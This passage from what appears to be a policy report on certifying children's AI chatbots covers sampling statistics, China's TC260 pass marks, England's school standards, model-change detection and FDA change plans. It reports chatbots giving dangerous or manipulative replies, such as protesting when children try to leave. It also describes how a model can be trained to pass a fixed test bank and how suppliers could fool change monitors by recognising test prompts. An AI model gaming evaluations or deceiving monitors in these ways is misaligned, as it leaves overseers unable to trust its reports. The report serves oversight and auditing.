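A random sample of real conversations avoids part of this problem. It includes children's own spelling and phrasing in the proportions in which they occur, and the certifier doesn't need a theory of the model to estimate an average. Random sampling makes the resulting guarantee stronger than a benchmark score. Applying the same formula to a fixed list of questions only adds a margin of error to a benchmark score.

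*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that even an unbroken series of perfect test results proves little. The paper numbers all possible inputs and imagines a tester who checks inputs 0 to t at stage t. It then constructs a program for each stage that behaves correctly on every input up to t and incorrectly on every later one, so each program scores 100% when tested. A tester who looks only at the results can't distinguish this series from a series of programs that are always correct.

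The proof is sound and rules out any certificate that claims a changing product will never fail because it has passed every test so far. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't suggest that such a series is likely to arise by accident. The proof also depends on a tester who always stops at a known point. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 2% of them run longer than thirty turns, and it fails in half of those. A certifier that tests only conversations of up to thirty turns could repeat its test every year and never find a failure, although 10,000 conversations go wrong each day. If it instead drew 3,000 complete conversations at random from the logs, about 30 would contain a failure.

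## China's pass marks and England's school standards for generated content

A certifier can use statistics to work out how many conversations it needs to support a given failure rate, but someone has to decide which rate is acceptable. China has done so for public generative AI services by requiring at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. England's standards for AI products in schools cover much more of what worries parents but don't set an acceptable failure rate.

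### Filing a service in China

If a company offers the Chinese public a generative service that can shape public opinion, it must file the service through a local office of the internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The company assesses the service's safety and submits a report. If its app only calls a model that another company has already filed, it can register the app locally instead.

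TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out what the assessment should cover in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. That document was the basis for a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued as GB/T 45654-2025. The national standard took effect on November 1, 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own models have to meet it.

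The pass marks for generated content did not change. But the 90% mark is now in the main text, while the limits on refusals appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

### The 31 risks

| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | Inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining national unity; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other illegal content | 50 |
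| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation, health or other grounds | 50 |
| Commercial violations | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | Endangering physical or mental health; misusing a person's likeness; damaging reputation; damaging honor; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations | 20 |
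| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information and counseling | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that can't help the user | 20 |

The first group mixes content that most parents would want blocked with political speech that the Chinese government wants blocked. The plush toy that told an NBC News tester that Taiwan was part of China would presumably pass for that answer but fail if it called Taiwan a country. A certifier in another country could use the same method but would need its own list of content to block.

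The list also gives little weight to some of the worst harms to children. Advice on self-harm fits best under "endangering physical or mental health", which needs only 20 questions in a bank of at least 2,000. A model could fail all 20 and lose just one percentage point.

### Question banks, samples and refusals

The company builds its own question banks, which must cover every language and type of content the service supports. It should update them at least once a month.

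| What the company tests | Minimum bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for people to judge and 1,000 for software | At least 90% in each check |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

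The software check can use classification models or a keyword library, which must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. Keywords would probably miss Miko 3's suggestion that a child jump from "your roof, or a window", since none of those words is suspicious by itself.

The standard needs both limits on refusals. A model that refused every question about politics would easily meet the 95% mark but fail the other test, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A children's standard should also set both kinds of limit. A chatbot that answered every question about feelings with "ask a grown-up" would rarely say anything harmful, but it would be little help to a lonely child.

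Under TC260-003, the company may run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor. An in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. Officials may also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials put batches of questions to models as part of the review. That makes the process more than self-certification, although the public can't see the officials' questions or the models' answers.

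A filing also doesn't prove that the service met every requirement. Under TC260-003, a report can conclude that a service only partly meets the requirements, as long as the company explains each failure and how it plans to fix it. It is unclear how often the regulator accepts such reports.

### What a 90% pass shows

Suppose people judge a model's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions and accept 900, just enough to pass. By the same reasoning as for clean conversations, the certifier can be 95% confident that at least about 88% of the model's answers to the whole bank would be acceptable. The refusal test is less precise because its sample is smaller. A model that answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse also just passes, but its true rate of such answers could be as high as about 8%.

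So the standard allows 100 bad answers per 1,000 questions. Because the question bank concentrates on risky subjects, this figure, like Common Sense Media's 27%, isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. If one in 1,000 of the example chatbot's million daily conversations contained such a question, a 10% failure rate would mean 100 bad conversations a day. The standard's test doesn't measure how many conversations actually contain one.

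The 90% mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. This makes the test stricter in one respect, since the company can't rely on a filter to help a bad model pass. But users receive the finished product. A good filter could make it safer than the test suggests, and a system prompt that tells the model to play a jealous friend could make it worse. If the operator of the children's chatbot rented a filed model in China, it would normally only need to register its app. The pass mark would then cover the supplier's model but not the operator's prompt or filter.

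The method tests answers to individual questions and doesn't require long conversations, in which FoloToy's bear Kumma did worst.

A company can also train its model to pass the test. The standard suggests that developers collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to optimize the model, and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but although the standard names this collection separately from the test bank, its test method doesn't require the two to contain different questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 15% of new questions badly, and its developer trains it on the test bank until it fails only 5% of those questions. The model would now pass comfortably, but it would still fail a test with new questions if the training hadn't carried over to them. An outside tester with secret questions would detect this. Monthly updates help only if the company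 tests with questions it hasn't trained on, and the standard doesn't specify how many must be new.

After an "important" model update, the company must repeat its safety assessment in-house. The standard doesn't define "important", so the company decides whether a change needs testing. CSET, the Georgetown University center that translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter requirements, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

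### What the filing register adds

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction.

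A Chinese app must display the name of the filed model it uses and the filing or registration number. This notice lets users identify the model, which PIRG's testers could not do for Miko 3. But it doesn't give test scores, so users can't tell from it whether a service barely reached 90% or reached 99.9%.

Independent tests suggest what the filing process can miss. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on several DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. DeepSeek falls under the filing rules because it offers a public chatbot in China, and the downloaded model's output is close to the raw output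 that the Chinese standard covers. But the standard doesn't require question banks to include jailbreaks, so a model could do badly on this test and still honestly pass. The result is also more than a year old and concerns one developer, so it can't show how filed services in general behave.

### England's standards for schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. The department published the first version in January 2025 and on January 19, 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

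A product for pupils should "effectively and reliably" block harmful content, and its filter should keep working throughout a conversation. The filter should account for the pupil's age and needs, and handle images, several languages, common misspellings and abbreviations. The product should log prompts and replies and alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or reveals something that suggests danger. The most serious alerts go to the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

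The newer sections deal with conversations that may contain no forbidden content. Products should look for signs of distress, such as a sudden increase in requests for help or in night-time use, and always direct the pupil to human help. They should avoid phrases such as "You can trust me" that could isolate a child, and should not flatter pupils or use guilt to motivate them. They also shouldn't change how they respond when a pupil tries to leave. Miko 3 protested when testers wanted to leave, which would clearly break these rules in a school. kidSAFE's published requirements don't mention such protests.

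Under England's standards, suppliers should test with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions or models before release. Unlike the Chinese standard, the English ones don't limit testing before release to important updates. Suppliers are also responsible for assuring that companies further up the supply chain meet the standards that apply to them, so an operator that rents its model would again need advance notice of changes.

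The standards don't specify how much testing is "sufficient" or how often a "reliable" filter may fail. If a chatbot misses one in 50 hints of self-harm, its supplier could argue that it detects them reliably, and a parent could reasonably disagree.

Some of the requirements are much more precise. The product should end a session at a hard time limit and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. A school can check this in one afternoon. Products should also avoid statements such as "I think" outside limited role-play, and a tester could search a few thousand replies for them. But a language model will probably produce one occasionally, and without a stated tolerance it is unclear whether a single instance counts as a failure.

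### Who checks the English products

The standards don't name an outside checker. Suppliers are supposed to provide enough evidence that their products comply, and schools can use the standards when choosing a product. Teachmate (2026), which runs a platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard nine days after the January update. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards* claims that the tools from Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials, go beyond what the standards require. Both suppliers may be right, but they assessed their own products.

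In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspected that many tools in or near classrooms would not yet meet the new sections, though this was an informed guess and not based on testing. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary inquiry that existing certification for educational technology relies heavily on suppliers' documents, with limited independent checks of how systems behave.

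This may change, because the department is consulting on a certification scheme that it would run itself, according to Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026), and ministers may make participation compulsory if too few companies join. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools, among other products. If the department does the checking, suppliers won't be able to choose a lenient certifier, but its staff would still need a way to tell a pass from a failure. *Call for Submissions*, from the University of Oxford group AIEOU, asks for imagined examples of products that meet the standards, products that clearly fail and difficult cases in between. A good collection could help assessors agree on whether a given reply passes.

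### What a school could learn from each

Suppose a school is choosing between two homework chatbots. If both ran on filed Chinese models, the school could identify the models and would know that their developers had to assess them against a numerical standard. It wouldn't know the scores, or how either chatbot responds to a pupil who hints at self-harm. It would learn from two English suppliers' tables what each company says it does about such a pupil, but not how often this works. The English standards would be more useful for deciding what to ask and which features to try. The school could also set up a pupil account, type in a few worrying messages and see whether the safeguarding lead receives an alert.

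A pass mark is easier to enforce than England's standards because an outsider can repeat the test and may get a different score from the company's. In China, outsiders would need the question bank or a comparable one to do that. The English standards make it harder to train a product for one narrow test, but a supplier can nearly always describe its filter as effective.

The department's scheme could combine the two approaches by setting separate limits for the most serious requirements. Assessors might hold 300 conversations in which a simulated pupil hints at self-harm in different ways, and certify the product only if it alerts staff every time. As with 300 clean conversations, a pass would be evidence that the product misses no more than about 1% of hints, if the sample was random. A second limit on false alarms would prevent a supplier from passing with a product that flags every conversation,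 because staff would soon ignore its alerts.

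## Keeping watch after certification: changed models and rising failure rates

England's standards ask suppliers to test every new version of their products, but a supplier can do this only if it knows when its product has changed. Under continuous certification, a certificate stays valid only while the results of repeated checks on the live product stay within limits. The certifier has to notice both when the product has changed and when it has become worse. These are separate tasks, because a new model may be safer than the old one, and an unchanged chatbot can start to fail more often when different children use it.

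### What has to stay the same

A certificate for a chatbot's behavior covers a combination of parts, and a change to any of them can change the replies.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What the certifier should record |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, and the software and chips that run them | Model supplier | The exact version name, and saved answers for later comparison |
| System prompt | Operator | A hash, meaning a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character |
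| Filters | Operator or another supplier | Version and blocking threshold |
| Retrieval sources, such as documents the chatbot looks up | Operator or outside websites | A dated copy, or at least a list of permitted sources |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Operator, often using the supplier's defaults | Temperature, length limits, and whether the model reasons before answering |

A toy maker can keep most of its own parts unchanged, but not a model it rents. The toy sends a child's words to the supplier's servers and receives text back, and that text doesn't prove which model wrote it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit such services, points out that suppliers can save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or storing the weights less precisely.

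Changes can also be accidental or publicly announced. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went unnoticed for weeks. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. It announced this in its public changelog, but a toy maker that didn't read it would have kept selling the same toy without knowing that the model had changed.

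### GPT-4's prime numbers and model equality testing

The best-known early study of changing models compared labeled versions, so the changes it measured weren't secret. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

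The June version of GPT-4 scored about 50% without doing any mathematics, because half the numbers were prime and it called nearly all of them composite. It had largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The study is therefore better evidence that an update can change how a model follows instructions than that GPT-4 lost the ability to identify primes. That change still matters to a certifier, because a children's chatbot depends on the model following its system prompt.

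A year later, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a general test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The tester sends the same prompts to both and counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. If S is the average similarity between answers to the same prompt, the distance between the sets is

S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

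If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, so the distance between the two sets should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. Gao and colleagues also checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. At the 5% false alarm rate they used, only one or two services would be expected to fail the test by chance. Each check cost less than a dollar.

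Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers had a reference for comparison. If the weights are secret, a certifier would have to compare the model's answers with ones saved on the day of certification. The certifier could then detect later changes, but could not tell whether the supplier was using the promised model that day.

### Cheaper alarms

Newer methods cost far less because they need only one token per answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method compares averages. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

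The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Nobody outside the suppliers could confirm most of these. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. A toy maker might not get details either, so its contract should require the supplier to answer questions about model changes.

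Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned the necessary probabilities, but the 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only text. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, as Qwen was between "Queens" and "New York City". At temperature zero, even a tiny change to the weights can make the model choose the same one every time. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year.

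These alarms are almost too sensitive for certification. Both methods can often detect a single step of further training, but neither can tell a new model from a software update. A certifier that suspended the seal after every alarm would do so for many harmless changes. An alarm should trigger a test of the chatbot's behavior, the same day if possible. The toy maker would probably have to run the alarm or give the certifier access to its account with the supplier, because a child's app doesn't let anyone set the temperature to zero.

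A determined supplier could also evade the alarms by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the old model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that sending only a random share of requests to a substitute model greatly weakens statistical tests, and concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined cheat. According to the paper, the most robust solution is secure hardware that can prove which program it is running, but suppliers would have to adopt it.

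Most suppliers have little reason to work that hard to deceive a toy maker. A contract that requires them to announce changes, with a cheap alarm as a backup, should catch most ordinary updates and mistakes.

### Has the changed product become worse?

A large change can be an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, compared August and October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's API. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. By October that ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so a difference in method could have contributed to the change, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times. A certifier relying on an August test of ChatGPT-5 would have rated it worse than it was in October.

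*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for an outside certifier that can reach a model only through an API. The certified and current models answer the same prompts, and software scores both sets of answers for a behavior such as toxicity. The certifier can set a tolerance so that small differences don't count. When the researchers removed the safety training from three open models in stages, the test typically detected the damage within hundreds of prompts. It caught almost 80% of the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts, with a false alarm rate below 5%. But without a tolerance, the test flags a change in either direction, so someone still has to check whether the new model is worse.

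Testing a model only with reasoning switched on can miss a decline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model became steadily worse as that share rose. A toy maker might well switch reasoning off to make a toy answer faster. The certifier should test both settings, or state in the scope that the certificate covers only one. Kaplan tested one small model, damaged on purpose, so the effect in commercial models could be larger or smaller.

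Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is noise. Every certifier should copy this step, because it takes little effort and prevents embarrassing false claims that a model has changed.

### Why weekly tests end in a false alarm

To detect a rising failure rate, a certifier could judge a new sample every week and suspend the certificate if the result was significantly worse than the certified rate. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is

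1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

So a chatbot that never changed would have a 93% chance of losing its seal within a year. More frequent testing raises that chance. If a certifier reruns an ordinary significance test after every new conversation and never stops, it is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

The certifier could make each weekly test stricter by dividing the 5% among the 52 weeks. With 1,000 conversations a week and a certified failure rate of 0.1%, it would then need six failures in one week to suspend. If the failure rate rose to 0.5%, each weekly test would have only about a 38% chance of detecting the rise, and detection would take about 2,600 conversations on average.

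### A test that the certifier can read at any time

A sequential test avoids the problem by keeping one running score. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies several such tests to AI. The simplest dates back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

Suppose the certified failure rate is 0.1% and the certifier wants to catch a rise to 0.5%. The score starts at 1. After each sampled conversation, the certifier multiplies it by how much likelier the result would be at the higher rate:

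- A failure is five times as likely at 0.5% as at 0.1%, so it multiplies the score by 5.
- A clean conversation is slightly less likely (0.995 / 0.999), so it multiplies the score by about 0.996.

The certifier suspends the certificate when the score reaches 20. That happens at the second failure if it comes within the first 57 conversations, at the third if it comes within 459, or at the fourth if it comes within 861.

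The limit of 20 works because the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the chatbot has become worse. If the failure rate is still 0.1% or lower, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and no strategy for when to stop can leave her with more than $1 on average. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, she could stop there and average more than $1. So the chance of ever wrongly suspending a chatbot is at most 5%, however often the certifier checks the score. In this example the chance is about 3%, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

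If the failure rate is 0.5% from the start, suspension takes an average of 740 judged conversations by the textbook approximation. The exact average is about 890, again because the score overshoots 20. If the certifier judges 100 of the example chatbot's million daily conversations, suspension takes about nine days, during which children have some 45,000 bad conversations. Judging 3,000 a day shortens this to about seven hours and roughly 1,500 bad conversations.

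The certifier can also act before the score reaches 20. For example, it could sample more heavily once the score reaches 5, without affecting the guarantee. A chatbot that stays within its limit has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5.

### Late rises and small rises

The simple score is slow to detect a chatbot that deteriorates after months of good behavior, which is a serious weakness. Clean conversations push the score far below 1, and later failures must first reverse that drop. After 10,000 conversations at the certified rate, a rise to 0.5% would typically take another 6,800 conversations to detect.

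Zhou and colleagues solve this by splitting the gambler's dollar among many possible starting dates. A certifier could stake 1/52 of it on each week of the year and add up the scores. If the rise begins at the start of a week, that week's stake alone reaches 20 after about 1,900 conversations on average. This is slower than the 890 for a rise present from the beginning, but the 5% guarantee still covers the whole year. Resetting the score to 1 every week would be faster, but each reset would add another chance of a false alarm.

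A test tuned to a fivefold rise also tends to miss a doubling. When the failure rate doubles to 0.2%, the score still falls on average, because clean conversations lower it more than failures raise it. A test tuned to 0.2% would detect a doubling present from the start after about 8,400 conversations. The certifier should therefore publish the size of the rise its test can detect, or parents may assume that an active seal rules out any rise.

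Sequential tests also let a certifier use the failures it has found to decide what to test next. If two failures concern bullying, it can sample more conversations about bullying, and the guarantee still holds as long as the certificate promises the same limit for every topic it might choose. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested software that extracted social information from clinical notes. Its accuracy varied from 58% to 100% by category, and the automated tester learned to concentrate on the weakest categories. Some of their tests reached a conclusion after about 20 cases, but a certifier working with a failure rate of 0.1% can't expect that, because failures are much rarer.

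They also prove that a tester can't meaningfully conclude that its search would have found nothing until it has used its planned budget, though it can declare a failure at any time. So a certifier could suspend a chatbot on the first day of a review period, but it shouldn't renew the certificate early just because the first week looked good.

### Who reads the children's conversations?

All of this requires someone to judge a steady stream of conversations between children and a chatbot. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own staff can usually see everything, outside auditors get partial access, and researchers and users see only the product's responses to them. The operator's staff therefore have the best view of the conversations, but they also have the strongest reason to overlook a failure.

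Sending conversations to the certifier reduces that conflict but creates a privacy problem, because children tell chatbots their names, their schools and what frightens them. COPPA lets parents refuse disclosures that aren't integral to the service, and a certifier's review may not count as integral. If some parents refuse, the sample no longer represents every child. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. The difficulties it found include privacy and fragmented logs, according to a summary by the consultancy iason.

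One compromise would keep the conversations on the operator's servers:

1. Every hour, the operator sends the certifier a list of random identifiers, one for each conversation, with no content.
2. The certifier picks identifiers at random, so the operator can't choose which conversations it examines.
3. A judge model that the certifier controls reads those conversations on the operator's servers, after software has removed names and addresses.
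4. A few trained reviewers read the ones it flags, and only the verdicts leave the building.

The operator could still leave bad conversations off the list. The certifier can check for this by holding conversations through its hidden accounts and seeing whether they appear on the list.

The test needs only the running scores, so the operator can delete a sampled conversation soon after the verdict, but then a second certifier can't judge it again. Keeping a small share of the conversations for 30 days, with parents' consent, would probably be enough to catch a lenient judge.

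The judge's errors directly affect the score. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good conversations and nobody reviews the flags, an acceptable chatbot would typically lose its certificate within a few hundred conversations. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, detecting a fivefold rise in the failure rate takes roughly 1,500 conversations instead of 890.

The judge also has to stay the same. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect the change at all. The biases don't cancel if the certifier upgrades the judge in between. The certifier should record the judge's version as carefully as the chatbot's, and have any new judge score some of the old conversations before relying on it.

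### Failures that are too rare or too slow

Random sampling is impractical for detecting a rise in the rarest failures. If the certified failure rate were one in a million, a certifier would need to judge about 890,000 conversations to catch a fivefold rise, which is nearly a full day of the example chatbot's traffic. For dangers such as explicit encouragement of suicide, it makes more sense to scan every conversation with software, have people check the hits, and review the certificate after a single confirmed case. Scanning will miss unusual wording, so parents and teachers also need an easy way to report what they hear.

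Other harms take too long to appear. A girl may gradually stop talking to her friends because she prefers the chatbot, even though a judge would accept every conversation she has with it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the correct verdict on a deployed system may arrive late or never. A certifier could follow a group of volunteer families over a school year, but the operator might replace the model twice before the results came in. The certifier should state on the certificate that it doesn't cover such effects.

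A score can rise for reasons outside the product, as with a shift toward teenage users. If the failure rate rises because a tragedy at a school leads many children to ask about death, suspending the certificate is still right, because the chatbot is now failing more children than the certificate allows. But the operator would need to improve how the chatbot handles the subject, since the chatbot hasn't changed and there is no earlier version to restore.

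### A certificate for a replaced part

When an operator deliberately replaces a part, the certifier wants to know how much of the old evidence still applies. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proposes a checkable certificate to accompany the replacement of a prompt, model or tool. Priami designed it for AI systems that write code, but the idea could apply to a chatbot.

The certificate first lists which differences matter, which for a chatbot might be whether a reply is safe, harmful or a refusal. It then gives an upper limit on how much each stage of the system can add to the difference between the old and new versions. The limits are added together, so if the new prompt accounts for at most 2 percentage points and the model and filter for at most 1 point each, the share of harmful replies can differ by no more than 4 points. The certificate also gives the probability that the measurements behind these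 limits are wrong. An outsider can check it from the samples and definitions without necessarily seeing the prompts, which would suit a supplier that wants to keep them secret.

A limit of four percentage points is far too loose for a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1%, and a tighter limit requires many more replies. By Priami's formula, measuring the difference between two prompts to within 0.1 percentage points, with three kinds of reply and 95% confidence, would take almost 25 million replies to each prompt. The only demonstration so far used six small sorting programs and no language model.

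The certificate also covers only the differences listed in it. In the demonstration, a check of only the sorted list found no difference between two programs, although one also altered the original data. Similarly, a chatbot certificate based only on counts of harmful words would miss a new model that used flattery to keep children talking all night. A close match shows only that the new version behaves like the old one, including its mistakes.

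## FDA change plans and the EU rule on substantial modification

An operator that replaces a chatbot's model needs to know whether the chatbot's certificate is still valid. Two product safety regimes have rules for products that change after assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a list of future changes to a medical device together with the device. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but can exempt changes that the company planned from the start.

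### How a change plan works

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely unchanged. If a company makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This works poorly for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

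In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (change plan). The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company doesn't need a new application for a change consistent with an approved plan.

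A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterward. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
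- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original device's. Comparing each update with the original limits the total loss. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the one before, detection could fall ten points over ten updates even though every update passed.

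A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within the conditions and patients the FDA approved it for. It must also be specific enough to test. In another example, a company makes software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. It plans to support more smartphones, provided their cameras meet a minimum specification. The plan doesn't cover a thermal camera or a version for patients, so each needs a new application.

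A company that makes a planned change but departs from the protocol will usually have to apply again too. The FDA gives the example of a company that retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to check it against a different reference standard. A company also generally needs a new application to change the plan itself, so it can't simply lower a pass mark after seeing a bad result. If a company sells the changed device without the necessary approval, the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

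Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use their plans. They could count the plans, because the FDA's database notes when a device has an authorized one. But a company that makes a planned change documents it in its own files and doesn't have to submit it for review, so the count wouldn't show how many updates companies have released under their plans or how many failed the tests.

### UpDoc's insulin app

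In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, together with its change plan. A doctor sets the treatment plan. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the "UpDoc Agent", and the app calculates the next insulin dose from the doctor's settings. If the patient reports a symptom the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

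The table takes the permitted changes from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* and the limits from UpDoc's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter. The decision summary refers to six categories but lists only five.

| Category | Examples of permitted changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings and definitions | Target range for fasting glucose; highest dose a doctor can set | No change to the clinical decision logic |
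| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins and biosimilars | Only the products and their configuration tables |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; sliding scales | Must stay within the cleared dosing logic |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; new layouts and icons | No change to safety-critical steps |
| Data input | New glucose monitors; voice commands | No change to the type or quality of data required |

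An update must pass every automated test. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic. UpDoc also has to notify patients and doctors of changes. The company did no clinical testing for the clearance, which was based on tests of the software, its security and its ease of use.

A 100% pass rate is a reasonable requirement for a calculation with one right answer, but conversation is different. A patient may say her glucose was "one fifteen, no, one fifty", and the app has to record 150. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, identifies misrecording what a patient says as the main risk if ordinary code calculates the dose. Even if the app recorded 3,000 randomly chosen spoken readings correctly, its error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000,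 by the same formula as for clean conversations.

Innolitics also found that the FDA's public record doesn't identify a language model, a version or a prompt. The listed changes don't include replacing a language model, so UpDoc would probably have to assess that change outside the plan.

A children's chatbot has no dose calculator at its core, so its operator can copy this design only in part. For example, the operator could write a fixed reply for children who mention self-harm and test that the app displays it correctly whenever the filter raises an alert. The operator could still only estimate statistically how often the filter misses a hint.

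### The FDA and generative devices in late 2026

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what UpDoc called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Innolitics wasn't certain that this referred to the December clearance. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Both accounts may be true if UpDoc's language model only collects information and ordinary code does the regulated calculation, but the public record doesn't show whether the software works that way.

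The FDA had no settled policy. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. DHInsights quotes the paper's warning that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not be appropriate" for generative devices.

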